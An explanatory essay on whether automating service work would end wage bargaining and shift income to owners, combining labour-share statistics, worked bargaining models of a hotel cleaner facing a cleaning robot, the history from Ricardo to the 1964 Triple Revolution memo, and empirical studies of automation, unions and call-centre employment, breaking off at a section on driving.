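# Whether automating service work would end bargaining over wages, and how income would be distributed without wages

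## The claim, and how wages distribute income today

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Farms and factories automated first, and most workers in rich countries now do service work, such as cleaning, driving, selling, teaching, nursing, answering phones and keeping accounts. Robots and AI systems have started to do parts of this work too. Most households in these countries live on wages, so wages are the main way rich countries distribute what they produce. Machines that could do service jobs cheaply would put both the jobs and this way of distributing income in doubt.

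A pessimistic argument about where this leads has five steps:

1. Machines will do most service work for less than a worker can accept.
2. Workers get a share of what firms earn because refusing to work costs the employer something.
3. Once a machine can step in, refusal costs the employer nothing.
4. Workers have no other lever of equal strength.
5. Income and control therefore pass to the owners, the people who hold the companies, machines, computing power and land.

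The argument makes a demanding assumption, that machines will undercut even the lowest pay that people could live on or would accept, after the employer has also paid to supervise the machine and repair its mistakes. Employers in US service industries paid an average of $46.03 for an hour of work in early 2026, $32.41 in wages and the rest in benefits, according to *Service-Providing Industries*, a data page from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A machine at $40 an hour would be cheaper than that average, but many workers could then offer to do the job for less than $40.

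The next two steps concern bargaining power, which is the share of the gain from a job that a worker, alone or in a union, can obtain by being able to refuse to work. If a hotel's cleaners walk out on a Friday, the hotel loses a weekend's bookings, so it will pay something to avoid that. The hotel's fallback is what it would earn without the cleaners. Being able to rent a cleaning robot improves that fallback, so the cleaners' wage can fall before the hotel rents one.

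The claim that workers have no other lever of equal strength is the broadest of the five statements, since it rules out votes, laws and boycotts. The conclusion also depends on there being few owners, which the list leaves out. If every household held the same stake in the companies and machines, income could move from wages to profits and the average household would lose nothing. Real stakes are very unequal. The columnist Matt Bruenig notes that market economies in general pay people for their labour and pay returns to people who own wealth, and that a small percentage of people own most of the wealth. He uses this to argue that ordinary welfare states already have the remedy (Bruenig (2026), *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*). Bruenig doubts that a handful of AI developers could keep most of the gain from automation, because firms can switch between hundreds of competing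 models. But the owners in the argument could just as well be the shareholders of a supermarket chain that has replaced its cashiers.

### Service work and its share of jobs

Service work is paid work that does something for a customer or firm rather than producing a physical good. It includes cleaning, care, driving, retail and customer support, as well as teaching, accounting and surgery. Official statistics come close to this definition but classify workers by their employer's industry rather than by the work they do. A cleaner employed directly by a car maker counts towards manufacturing, while the same cleaner hired through a contractor counts towards services.

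On that measure, service-providing industries had 61% of US jobs outside farming in 1946, 81% in 2000 and 86% in 2009, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found the share roughly unchanged over the following fifteen years. There were about 137.4 million of these jobs in May 2026. According to the Bureau's *Industry Projections Evaluation*, manufacturing had 8.1% of employment in 2024, construction 5.2% and mining 0.4%, while retail alone had 9.8%. International figures use a similar grouping. In QoG's *Employment in services (% of total employment) (modeled ILO)*, which is built on International Labour Organization estimates, services include trade, restaurants, hotels, transport, communications, finance, property, business services, and community, social and personal services.

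If services account for 86% of jobs outside farming, the forecast that machines will do "most" service work covers at least 43% of all nonfarm work, in occupations as different as truck driving and nursing.

### Where household income comes from

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal income*, the standard US measure, counts what people receive for their labour, land and capital, plus transfers, which are payments not made in return for work, such as state pensions and unemployment benefit. In 2024 pay and benefits made up roughly three fifths of the total. Interest, dividends and rent made up about a fifth, transfers a little under a fifth, and self-employed earnings about a twelfth. (The parts add up to more than the whole because the statisticians subtract social insurance contributions.) All the large sources are still growing. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and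 Outlays, October 2026* (2026) attributes that month's $201.8 billion rise in personal income mainly to compensation, government benefits and receipts on assets.

Wages are the largest source of income, yet most Americans do not earn one. In November 2026, 59.3% of people aged 16 and over had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the official figures. Of the roughly 110 million who did not, only 6.9 million counted as unemployed, meaning that they were looking for work. The rest were mostly retired, studying, ill or caring for someone. Even in the prime working ages, usually 25 to 54, the share with a job was 80.7% (Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). When children are included, fewer than half of Americans have a job.

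People without jobs live on a relative's wage, on savings and property, or on transfers, many of which governments fund by taxing other people's wages. A collapse in wages would therefore affect many people besides those who earned them. The same figures also weaken the argument a little, because they show that a very large group already has an income without being able to withhold any labour. Membership of that group changes constantly. Bruenig points out that Americans move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year.

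Economists track the division between workers and owners with the labour share, the part of national income paid for work. The remainder, which goes to owners of assets as profit, interest and rent, is the capital share. For any group of firms the arithmetic is

labour share = (pay per hour × hours) ÷ (price × output) = pay per hour ÷ (price × output per hour).

The labor share falls whenever pay per hour grows more slowly than the value of what an hour produces. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7% for US businesses outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous year, an index of the share (2017 = 100) fell from 95.3 to 93.7, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). A broader measure that includes government and farming has also fallen.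 Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), citing the Commerce Department, reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income.

The pessimistic argument predicts a falling labour share, but the details fit it poorly so far. Over the same four quarters, hours worked rose by 0.2% and hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation. Workers kept their jobs and gained a little, but owners gained much more, as profit per unit of output at non-financial companies rose by 18.7%. The decline is not new either. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes a substantial fall in the labour share over four and a half decades, most of which passed before modern AI existed. Automation, weaker unions or firms with more power to raise prices can all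 reduce the share, and the total alone does not show which of these caused the fall.

### Scarcity, bargaining and political influence

The five steps treat a wage as something workers extract by threatening to withhold their work. Such threats can account for part of a wage, but in the simplest economic model of a labour market, workers earn wages, sometimes very good ones, without making any threats.

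In that model, perfect competition, there are so many employers and workers that none of them can move the wage. Suppose every delivery firm in a city pays $30 an hour. Each firm keeps hiring until one more driver would bring in only $30, and a firm that cut its offer to $29 would soon lose its drivers to a rival. Nobody negotiates, and when a driver quits, the firm hires another at $30 and is no worse off. So even without automation, a driver in this market can't hurt an employer by refusing to work. Drivers still earn $30, because customers value deliveries and only a limited number of people are available to make them.

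Now suppose that the drivers at one unusually profitable firm have a union, which has won them $36. Their outside option, meaning what they would have without a deal, is a $30 job across town. The extra $6 is a worker rent, and it does depend on the drivers' ability to refuse work, since the firm pays it to avoid a strike.

Then driverless vans become available at $20 an hour. The union drivers lose their $6, as the argument predicts, because a strike no longer stops deliveries. The other drivers had no rent to lose, but they lose money too, because no firm will pay a person $30 for what a van does for $20. A driver whose next-best job is stocking shelves at $24 will take that job. The price of the substitute causes this fall from $30 to $24, not any change in bargaining, and the fall stops at $24 because shelf-stocking still needs people. If thousands of former drivers apply for the same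 work, that wage will fall as well. For wages to go on falling everywhere, machines would have to undercut people in the other jobs too.

Wages could therefore continue after bargaining ends. The steps about refusal show, at most, that workers would lose their rents. For income to pass to the owners, human work would have to stop being scarce across most of the economy. How much workers would lose from the end of bargaining depends on how much of their pay today is rent. Changing jobs takes time and many towns have few employers, so no actual labour market is perfectly competitive, and most workers probably earn some rent.

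A skill can also stop being scarce while people still do the job. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give the example of aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and training and federal certification keep the supply small. The economists imagine an AI tool, worn on a hard hat, that would guide an uncertified person through inspections and repairs so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do them. An airline with this tool would still need people to do the work, but it could hire almost anybody, and the certificate would lose its value even if no strike had been lost and no job eliminated. The economists also imagine a tool that would suggest tests and handle paperwork for trained mechanics, letting them do more with their experience. They expect AI to automate many core roles in customer service and driving and make the skills involved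 less valuable, but they judge the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craft workers ill-suited to full automation at present.

Political influence is separate from both kinds of pay. It is the ability to make a government tax, spend and legislate in one's favour, and people can have it without a job. Retired people cannot strike, yet pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of rich countries. A pessimist could reply that pensioners have always lived among voters who earned wages and employers who needed workers, and that their influence might not last if that changed. That is a claim about politics, which the economics of wages cannot settle.

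### Ricardo, Keynes and the Triple Revolution

The English economist David Ricardo gave the worry its first rigorous form in 1821, in the chapter "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had previously thought that machinery benefited every class, and the chapter retracted that view. In its main example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes each year to support workers. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, and the capitalist lives on the £2,000 of profit. One year, the capitalist has half of the workers build a machine, so the year ends with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of goods. After the capitalist takes the usual £2,000, £5,500 is left to employ workers, down from £13,000. The capitalist's wealth and income are unchanged, but more than half of the workers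 have lost their support.

Ricardo thought machines did less harm when owners paid for them gradually out of new savings. He advised governments not to discourage machinery, because capital would move abroad if they did. The chapter also describes machines and labour as constantly competing, with firms often adopting machines only once wages rise. On this view, the price of a machine limits the wage whether or not workers bargain. This is the scarcity half of the modern argument.

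John Maynard Keynes was more optimistic in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren". He popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" for what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he expected it to be temporary. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high and a fifteen-hour week might be enough. He wrote very little in the essay about who would own the machines, and assumed that the gains would spread.

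In March 1964, President Lyndon Johnson received a memorandum about how resources are distributed from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964). Its signers included the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the chemist Linus Pauling, the union leader Ralph Helstein and the writer Michael Harrington. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The committee observed that Americans generally got a share of the country's resources by holding a job. It argued that machines needing little human help would break this link. The machines would absorb a growing share of the resources, and the people they displaced would fall back on meagre benefits. Goods that those people would have bought would go unproduced, so other workers would lose their jobs too.

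By the committee's count, the economy added 4.3 million jobs between 1957 and 1962, but private industry created only about 200,000 of them "through its own efforts". Private job creation had almost stopped except in services, where cybernation was just beginning. The committee concluded that if cybernation of services worked as well as many authorities expected, the private sector would add no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

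The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution proposed an income for every individual and family as a matter of right. For the transition it proposed public works, low-cost housing, training for another 100,000 teachers a year and wider use of an excess profits tax. It also wanted unions to negotiate for people whom machines had already put out of work, organise the unemployed and gain a say over how their own pension funds invested. These union proposals fit poorly with the committee's forecast, because a union bargains with the labour of its employed members, and the committee expected their number to keep falling. Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, dissented from the whole transitional programme. They held that machines would take the new conventional jobs too, so such measures suited the old economy of scarcity. In a reply that the committee printed with the memorandum, the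 White House pointed to its war on poverty and a planned commission on technological change.

*The Cybernetic Revolution*, an undated essay, makes the bargaining version of the claim almost in full. It argues that cybernation would remove the one slight protection people without property had always had, which was that the propertied could not live without their labour and so never let all of them starve.

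The 1964 forecast has not come true. The sociologist Daniel Bell later called the cybernetic revolution illusory, since the expected leap in productivity never came. Private employers kept hiring, especially in services. The whole US economy had 69 million jobs when the committee wrote, and by 2026 service-providing industries alone had about twice that many. Martin Ford, a writer on automation, argued in his 2015 book *Rise of the Robots* that the committee had been premature rather than wrong, and cited stagnant wages and the falling labour share as signs that its predictions were starting to come true.

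## How the option of using a machine lowers a bargained wage

The unionised drivers in the delivery example lost their rent all at once because driverless vans cost far less than their pay from the start. More often, machines start out expensive and get cheaper over time. In the standard theory of wage bargaining, pay starts to fall before any employer has bought a machine, while the machine still costs more than the worker.

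### The bargained wage

Take a hotel cleaner whose hour of work is worth $30 to the hotel once it has paid for everything except the cleaner. The cleaner's outside option is $16 an hour. Any wage between $16 and $30 is better for both of them than no deal, so the joint gain from the job is $14 an hour. The cleaner's share of that gain is b, a number between 0 and 1 that measures bargaining power:

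wage = outside option + b × (value of the work − employer's fallback − outside option).

If the hotel earns nothing from an uncleaned room, its fallback is zero. With b = 0.5, the wage is 16 + 0.5 × (30 − 16) = $23, of which $7 is worker rent.

The formula goes back to the mathematician John Nash, whose 1950 solution to the bargaining problem economists later extended to sides of unequal strength. It selects the wage w that makes

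(w − 16)^b × (30 − w)^(1 − b)

as large as possible. The first bracket is the cleaner's gain and the second is the hotel's. A slightly higher w raises the first term at the proportional rate b/(w − 16) and lowers the second at the rate (1 − b)/(30 − w). The product peaks where the two rates are equal, and solving that equation gives w = 16 + b × (30 − 16). The theory does not explain b. Patience, savings or a strike fund could all raise it, and economists who need a number often just use 0.5.

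Suppose the hotel can rent a cleaning robot for $24 an hour, including supervision and repairs. Without the cleaner it would then earn 30 − 24 = $6, so its fallback rises from nothing to $6 and the joint gain falls from $14 to $8. The wage becomes 16 + 0.5 × (24 − 16) = $20. The threat of automation has lowered the wage by $3 an hour, although the hotel has not rented the robot and has no reason to, since the cleaner was cheaper even at $23. Bargaining power in the strict sense, b, is still 0.5, but there is less to share.

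The wage also no longer depends on the $30 that an hour of cleaning is worth. It is now the outside option plus b × (cost of the machine − outside option). If a good season made an hour of cleaning worth $40, a hotel with no access to robots would end up paying $28, while one that could rent the $24 robot would still pay $20.

Economists disagree about whether an option that nobody would take should matter this much. A hotel that pays $23 for a cleaner would not switch to a $24 robot, and the cleaner knows it. Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom argued in 2008 that the realistic threat in wage talks is to drag them out rather than walk away for good. On that view, the robot's price caps the wage and has no effect unless it falls below what the hotel would have paid anyway.

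| Cost of the robot per hour | Wage if the fallback always counts | Wage if the robot is only a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| No robot, or more than $30 | $23 | $23 |
| $28 | $22 | $23 |
| $24 | $20 | $23 |
| $20 | $18 | $20 |
| $16 | $16 | $16 |
| Less than $16 | The robot replaces the cleaner | The robot replaces the cleaner |

Under both accounts, the wage is $16 when the robot costs $16, and the worker no longer earns any rent. If the robot costs less, the job disappears, because no wage is acceptable to both the worker and the employer. The accounts differ on whether a machine that costs more than the worker can lower the wage, and so on whether technology that employers have not adopted can already be holding down pay.

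The outside option can fall as well. If other hotels rent robots, the cleaners they let go will apply for the same jobs. If this lowers the outside option from $16 to $12, the wage falls from $20 to $18 where the $24 robot is available. At an old inn whose stairs no robot can climb, the wage falls from $23 to $21, even though a robot couldn't do the job there. A lower outside option also keeps some people in work at lower wages. A hotel that could rent a robot for $14 would replace a cleaner who could earn $16 elsewhere, but it would keep one who could earn only $12 and pay her $13.

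How far workers' outside option falls depends on hiring in the rest of the economy. *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024) cites a 2018 estimate by David Autor and Anna Salomons that a 1% rise in an industry's productivity cuts its own employment by about 0.1%, and that gains in other industries more than make up for this. Jisung Park, Paul Stainier and Anna Stansbury studied US workers whose alternatives improved because of the mix of industries around them. Wages went up and injuries went down, by about 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of improvement, according to their abstract in National Affairs' *real work*. Unemployment benefit also raises the outside option, and a basic income might.

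The example also assumes that the robot does the cleaner's whole job. Thompson (2026) argues that when a machine takes over only part of a job, pay falls if the remaining tasks need less expertise, as with the imagined repair tool for aircraft mechanics, and rises if they need more.

### Bargaining over wages alone, or over wages and jobs

A cleaner who bargains alone settles the wage and the job together. A union bargains for many people, often only over pay. Suppose a union has won $23 an hour for all the hotel's cleaners, while the hotel keeps the right to decide how many it employs. If the robot's price then falls to $20 an hour, the hotel replaces every cleaner whose rooms the robot can manage. It saves $3 an hour on each, while each replaced cleaner loses $7 an hour.

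If the talks had covered jobs too, the two sides could have agreed on $18 and no replacements. The hotel would have paid $2 less than the robot costs, and the cleaners would have kept $2 of their rent. A union that bargains over wages alone can see the risk of replacement and ask for less than $23, but it gets no promise of jobs in return.

Economists call the joint deal efficient, but Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, points out that unions and employers seldom bargain over employment. In Germany they mostly set pay for a whole industry and region and leave each firm to decide its own staffing.

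When workers and employers bargain over both wages and jobs, a cheaper machine lowers pay in the jobs that remain. When they bargain over wages alone, more of the harm comes from the loss of well-paid jobs, and a study of the remaining workers' pay could miss most of it.

### When the employer sets the wage

Many service workers never bargain and can only accept or reject the wage an employer posts. Employers can pay them less than the work is worth, because a worker who wants to leave has to search for another job, change a commute, rearrange childcare and perhaps switch health insurance. Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours stronger unions, draw on a 2003 account by the economist Alan Manning in which these ordinary difficulties are enough to give employers power over pay, even when there are other employers in town.

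Suppose ten people will clean for a hotel for $20 an hour, and the hotel would have to offer $21 to attract an eleventh. It would then have to pay all eleven $21. The eleventh cleaner would cost $21 plus $1 more for each of the other ten, or $31 an hour, which is more than the $30 an hour the work is worth. So the hotel stops at ten and pays each of them $20 for work worth $30.

A robot changes this calculation even though nobody negotiates. Suppose the hotel can cut the hourly wage by $1 for each cleaner it does without, and a robot costs $24 an hour. The cheapest way to get ten hours of cleaning is now seven cleaners at $17 and three robots, for $191 instead of $200 for ten cleaners. The hotel rents robots that cost more than its workers because employing fewer people lowers the pay of the rest. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that this kind of employer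 power generally works like a tax on hiring and leads firms to automate too much.

Technology can also reduce worker rents without replacing anyone. Bivens and Zipperer cite a 1985 argument by Samuel Bowles that employers get people to work hard mainly by watching them closely or by paying them well enough that they fear losing the job. Both cost money, so software that makes watching cheaper, as it can for drivers or call-centre staff, gives employers less reason to pay well.

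### Pay where machines have not arrived

The simplest test of whether the threat of automation lowers wages is whether people in automatable jobs earn less, even where employers have not automated. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, with an index of how easily machines could do each job. The threat lowered wages, especially where unions had a larger presence. It also reduced the extra pay for experience in an occupation.

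Such an index may also reflect other things automatable jobs have in common, such as competition from imports, and the survey does not record which machines an employer owns. Arnoud planned a test on UK records that link workers to their employers, according to Equitable Growth's notice of a 2018 research grant, *Automation threat and wage bargaining*. Such records allow comparisons between firms that a household survey does not.

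Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, included the threat of automation in a model of the whole US economy. In the model, each firm with an unfilled job draws a random cost of automating it every quarter. If the cost is low enough, the firm automates and withdraws the job. Otherwise it advertises for a worker. An unfilled job is worth something because the firm may automate it later, and that value is the employer's fallback when it bargains with an applicant. The wage follows the same rule as the hotel cleaner's, with the value of a job over its whole future instead of the value of an hour.

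The two economists set b at 0.5 and estimated the costs of automation by fitting the model to quarterly US figures on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. In the fitted model, a firm has about a 9.6% chance of automating an unfilled job each quarter. That chance rises in booms, so the threat of automation holds wages back when a shortage of workers would normally push them up. Without the threat, swings in the ratio of vacancies to unemployment would be 36% smaller relative to swings in wages.

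The 36% rests on Leduc and Liu's assumption that the threat works as the formula describes, so it does not measure lost pay. They found that a model with this feature reproduces the ups and downs of the labour market better, but another reason for sluggish wages might explain them equally well. Their comparison of US industries over two decades gives more direct evidence. When computing equipment became relatively cheaper, real wages fell more in the industries most exposed to automation, even after they allowed for unionisation and for how easily firms could move work abroad. Unemployment also fell more in those industries and vacancies rose more. Lower pay together with easier job-finding is hard to explain by machines replacing people, but it fits the model, in which the option to automate makes creating a job more attractive.

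Byambasuren measured employers' power directly, in German manufacturing between 1997 and 2018, as the ratio of what one more worker would bring in to what the worker is paid. Byambasuren estimated how much output rises when a plant adds labour, divided this by the share of revenue that goes on pay, and corrected for the plant's power to charge customers more than its costs. The average ratio was 1.27, so workers received 79 cents of each euro that one more worker would bring in. At the median plant they received 89 cents. The hotel cleaner, paid $23 for work worth $30, gets 77 cents of each dollar, and 67 cents once the robot is available. Byambasuren cites a comparable estimate of 65 cents for the United States.

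To see whether robots widened the gap, Byambasuren used each district's mix of industries to estimate its exposure to the spread of robots in car making. Local conditions in Germany might affect both robots and pay, so the study used only the part of this exposure that robot installations in six other European countries could predict. On average, exposure had no detectable effect on employers' power. The ratio rose clearly only for workers doing routine tasks in East German districts with low union coverage. For them, one more robot per 1,000 workers, about four years' growth at the average pace, raised the ratio by 0.05. A routine worker earning the average of 77 cents would lose about three cents.

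There are reasons to expect an effect in that group. East German plants are smaller, and workers there are reluctant to move west, so their outside options were already poor. But the study split workers into twelve groups by region, union coverage and type of task. Even if robots had no effect in any group, there would be a 46% chance of at least one result significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the twelve tests were independent.

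Byambasuren attributes the effect to the threat of automation because a district's exposure did not predict how many robots its plants bought. But the purchase data start only in 2014, and the effect on pay is concentrated before 2009 and absent from the 2014–2018 data, so this check misses the years when the effect mainly occurred. Exposed plants also cut routine jobs. The people who lost those jobs, or were never hired, would have competed for the remaining work, and that alone could have weakened everyone's outside option. Exposure had no detectable effect on wages themselves. If the gap between the value of routine work and its pay still widened, the work must have become more valuable while its pay stayed the same, much as the cleaner's wage stays at $20 in a good season.

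### Strong unions and weak unions

Arnoud found that the threat does more harm where unions are strong, while Byambasuren found harm only where they are weak. The hotel example can produce either result.

Cleaners whose union gives them b = 0.8 earn $27.20 if no robot is available and $22.40 if their employer could use a $24 robot instead, a loss of $4.80. Cleaners with b = 0.2 go from $18.80 to $17.60, a loss of $1.20. Members of a strong union lose more because the union had won them more rent, which fits the American finding.

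But a union may also be able to make the machine more expensive. If the contract obliges the hotel to retrain or compensate anyone a robot replaces, at a cost of $6 for every hour the robot works, the $24 robot costs $30 and the hotel's threat to use it is no longer credible. German workers have some means of raising the cost this way, since elected works councils take part in the daily running of many plants. A single employer also has less room to make such a threat when a pay agreement covers its whole industry. American unions mostly bargain with one employer at a time, usually with less say over how the work is organised. So a plausible reading is that power over pay gives workers more to lose from a machine, while power over how the employer uses machines protects them. Neither study tests this, and they measure different outcomes, since Arnoud looked at wages and Byambasuren at the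 gap between wages and the value of the work.

Unions can also change who bears the loss. Huetsch compared local labour markets across the United States since 1980. Where more of the exposed workers belonged to unions, young workers' pay and employment fell further relative to older workers', and total employment declined faster. Huetsch argues that unions make layoffs expensive, so firms that expect to automate shrink by not hiring. Measured losses in the same place would therefore be larger in a study that includes newcomers than in one that follows only existing employees, whom the union protects.

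The threat may also change b. Byambasuren cites a Danish study in which the option of moving work abroad reduced union membership, and an American study in which people who feared losing their job to a machine were more inclined to join a union.

### Rents that disappear with the job

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied workers whose tasks machines did take over. They divided the US workforce into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth, and estimated what share of each group's tasks automation removed between 1980 and 2016. They based each estimate on the industries the group worked in, how much of its work was routine, and how far robots, specialised machinery and software had reduced the labour share in each industry.

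Their theory starts from the wage that the employer pays. A firm looking for savings will automate a $23 job before a $16 one, even if the same people could do both. Machines therefore go first to the jobs that pay the most rent. In the simplest version, which ignores displaced workers crowding into other groups' jobs, a group's average pay changes by

2 × growth in output − 2 × share of tasks lost − 0.35 × share of tasks lost.

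Acemoglu and Restrepo took the 2 from earlier research, and it reflects how hard it is to make up for less of one task with more of another. The first term is the gain from a richer economy, and the second is the fall in demand for the group's work. The third is lost rent, which depends on how much more the automated jobs paid than the alternatives.

The 35% estimate comes from two methods. The first compares pay losses within each group. Workers at the bottom of a group's pay range presumably earn no rent, so their losses reflect only the fall in demand, and any additional loss among better-paid workers is lost rent. For every 10% of its tasks that a group lost, pay fell by about 16% in the lower part of the range and by 25–30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. The second method tracks movement out of jobs that paid rent. It counts a job as having paid rent if it paid well for a given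 kind of worker, if losing it led to a large pay cut, or if people rarely quit it. Groups that lost more tasks left such jobs faster. The estimates ranged from 19% to about 45%, with 35% in the middle. At 35%, a cleaner with a $16 outside option would have been earning $21.60.

Lost rent explains about a fifth of the fall in exposed groups' pay relative to other groups over these decades. The rest comes from a drop in demand for their work, which would have happened even in a market without bargaining.

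Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that the rent attached to each job stays fixed, so they leave out pay cuts in jobs that survive. If the threat of automation had also lowered pay in the remaining high-rent jobs, their comparison within groups would have detected it, but their tracking of workers between jobs would not. The within-group estimate is 37%, or 28% after an adjustment for unpleasant work, which is within the range of the other estimates. The threat therefore seems to have added little to the damage from displacement, though the range is wide enough that a modest effect is possible.

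### Machines or institutions

Other economists put less blame on machines. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that workers' loss of power explains weak wage growth and the falling labour share. According to Leduc and Liu, Stansbury and Summers found that technology and globalisation contributed to that loss, but less than the decline of unions and the growing power of shareholders did. Bivens and Zipperer go further and call technology an alibi. They blame employers' hostility to unions, long periods without a rise in the federal minimum wage, and governments that tolerated high unemployment.

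Their main evidence is that if technology hurt workers, the damage should be worst when technology advances fastest, which they measure by productivity. Output per hour grew by well over 2% a year for most of the three decades after the Second World War, when ordinary wages did well. It grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. In the late 1990s, the internet spread and productivity growth sped up, while low unemployment raised wages for most workers. They accept that AI could turn out differently, but in March 2024 they saw no evidence that it had.

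The timing argument works only if harmful automation shows up in productivity, and Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why it may not. When the $20 robot replaces the $23 cleaner, the hotel saves $3, but the cleaner moves from work worth $23 to work worth $16, so the economy is $4 worse off. They estimate that automation raised US productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016 through lower costs, but that moving people out of better jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain. The net gain was between 0.3% and 1.3% over 36 years. Such a technology could greatly reduce wages without showing up in the figures that Bivens and Zipperer use. They also estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, with lost rents accounting for 10 of those 52 points.

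Bivens and Zipperer also object that economists who blame technology always assume competitive labour markets. That does not apply to Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose model centres on worker rents. However, if the industries that bought the most robots also lost the most union members for separate reasons, Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates attribute some of the effect of union decline to automation. That would support Bivens and Zipperer's side.

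The two explanations overlap, so the wage loss can't be divided cleanly between them. In the hotel example, a fall in b from 0.5 to 0.2 costs the cleaner $4.20 an hour if there is no robot. The $24 robot costs the cleaner $3 if b stays at 0.5. Together they cost $5.40, not $7.20, because a cleaner with a weak union has less rent to lose to the robot. Whichever change came first accounts for more of the loss. In the United States, unions had been shrinking for decades before most of this automation, so the historical record may understate how much machines could have lowered wages under stronger unions.

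The dispute also concerns machines that mostly cost more than the lowest wage people would accept. The difference between b = 0.2 and b = 0.8 is worth $4.80 an hour to the cleaner at a robot price of $24, but nothing at $16. Stronger unions and a higher minimum wage can help workers a great deal while machines are expensive. If machines become very cheap, bargaining over pay alone cannot help, and workers would need a way to limit the use of machines or a better outside option.

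### Evidence from services

Little of this research is specifically about service work. Byambasuren left services out, partly because the method assumes that firms use labour only for production and not for things like marketing, and partly because service firms rarely used robots. In 2018 fewer than 1% of German workplaces outside manufacturing used them, compared with 7% of manufacturing plants. Acemoglu and Restrepo cover the whole economy, including the software that replaced clerks, but their data stop in 2016 and they assume that all automation saves as much as factory robots do, about 30% of costs. Arnoud's survey covers service workers along with everyone else, and Leduc and Liu's model does not distinguish them from other workers.

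Counting robots misses most of the automation that service firms use. Leduc and Liu cite US Census Bureau figures for 2018 showing that 28.3% of workers outside manufacturing were at firms that used advanced technology to automate tasks, compared with 52% in manufacturing. The technologies included AI, specialised software and cloud computing as well as robots.

One older case does concern a service job, and there the threat of automation raised some workers' pay. Byambasuren describes a 2023 study in which Cavounidis and colleagues looked at American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, in the early 1900s, when motor trucks were coming but nobody knew how soon. Young people avoided a trade they expected to disappear, so the workforce aged and shrank, and employers had to pay more to those who did join. The hotel formula omits this effect because it takes the supply of cleaners as given.

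## Which service jobs machines do, and which workers they still depend on

The wage in the hotel example depended on what the robot could do and what it cost. Companies seldom publish the full cost of their machines, but what the machines do is easier to check. In late 2026, machines handle much customer support and drive taxis in several American cities. In hotels, they mostly carry things and clean corridors. People still do almost all personal care work.

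### Customer support and office services

Customer support requires no physical work, so AI could take it over sooner than most service work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said it would be "totally gone". Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts that remark with the continued growth of the outsourcing industry in the Philippines.

The job cuts that companies attribute to AI are small so far. The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 heads of customer service, and 21% had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). If all the companies were the same size, that would be about 3.5% of all their agents. Of the leaders surveyed, 7% were already rehiring after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to. A Gartner analyst attributes these reversals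 to companies cutting staff based on what they expected AI to do. Other companies are still cutting, including Uber, which laid off 10% of its customer service team in July in favour of AI (Moon, 2026, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*).

Layoffs probably account for less of the change than hiring freezes. In Gartner's survey, 20% of leaders used forced reductions, while 45% reported a hiring freeze. Call centres lose many workers every year anyway, so a freeze shrinks them quickly. Newcomers bear the loss, as Huetsch argued they do in heavily unionised places.

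Worldwide, call-centre employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the other 62 since 2009. The most recent fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other white-collar employment until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then it has stalled or shrunk, while other white-collar employment there has kept growing. A general slump would have hit both, so the difference suggests that AI is a cause, but it could also come from something else specific to call centres, such as companies hiring too many agents during the pandemic.

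Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that overseas call-centre employment is still rising fast, and cites an economist who thinks AI is helping the industry expand. This is hard to reconcile with Revelio Labs' finding of stagnation in the kind of country that should be gaining the work. Both accounts could be right if American companies are moving support work abroad while other clients cut back.

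The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25–50%. Even a 50% cut would leave half the cost, much of which would presumably still go to paying people. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI assistance made support agents more productive and helped the least experienced most. Experienced agents then have less of an advantage over beginners to charge for.

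### Driving

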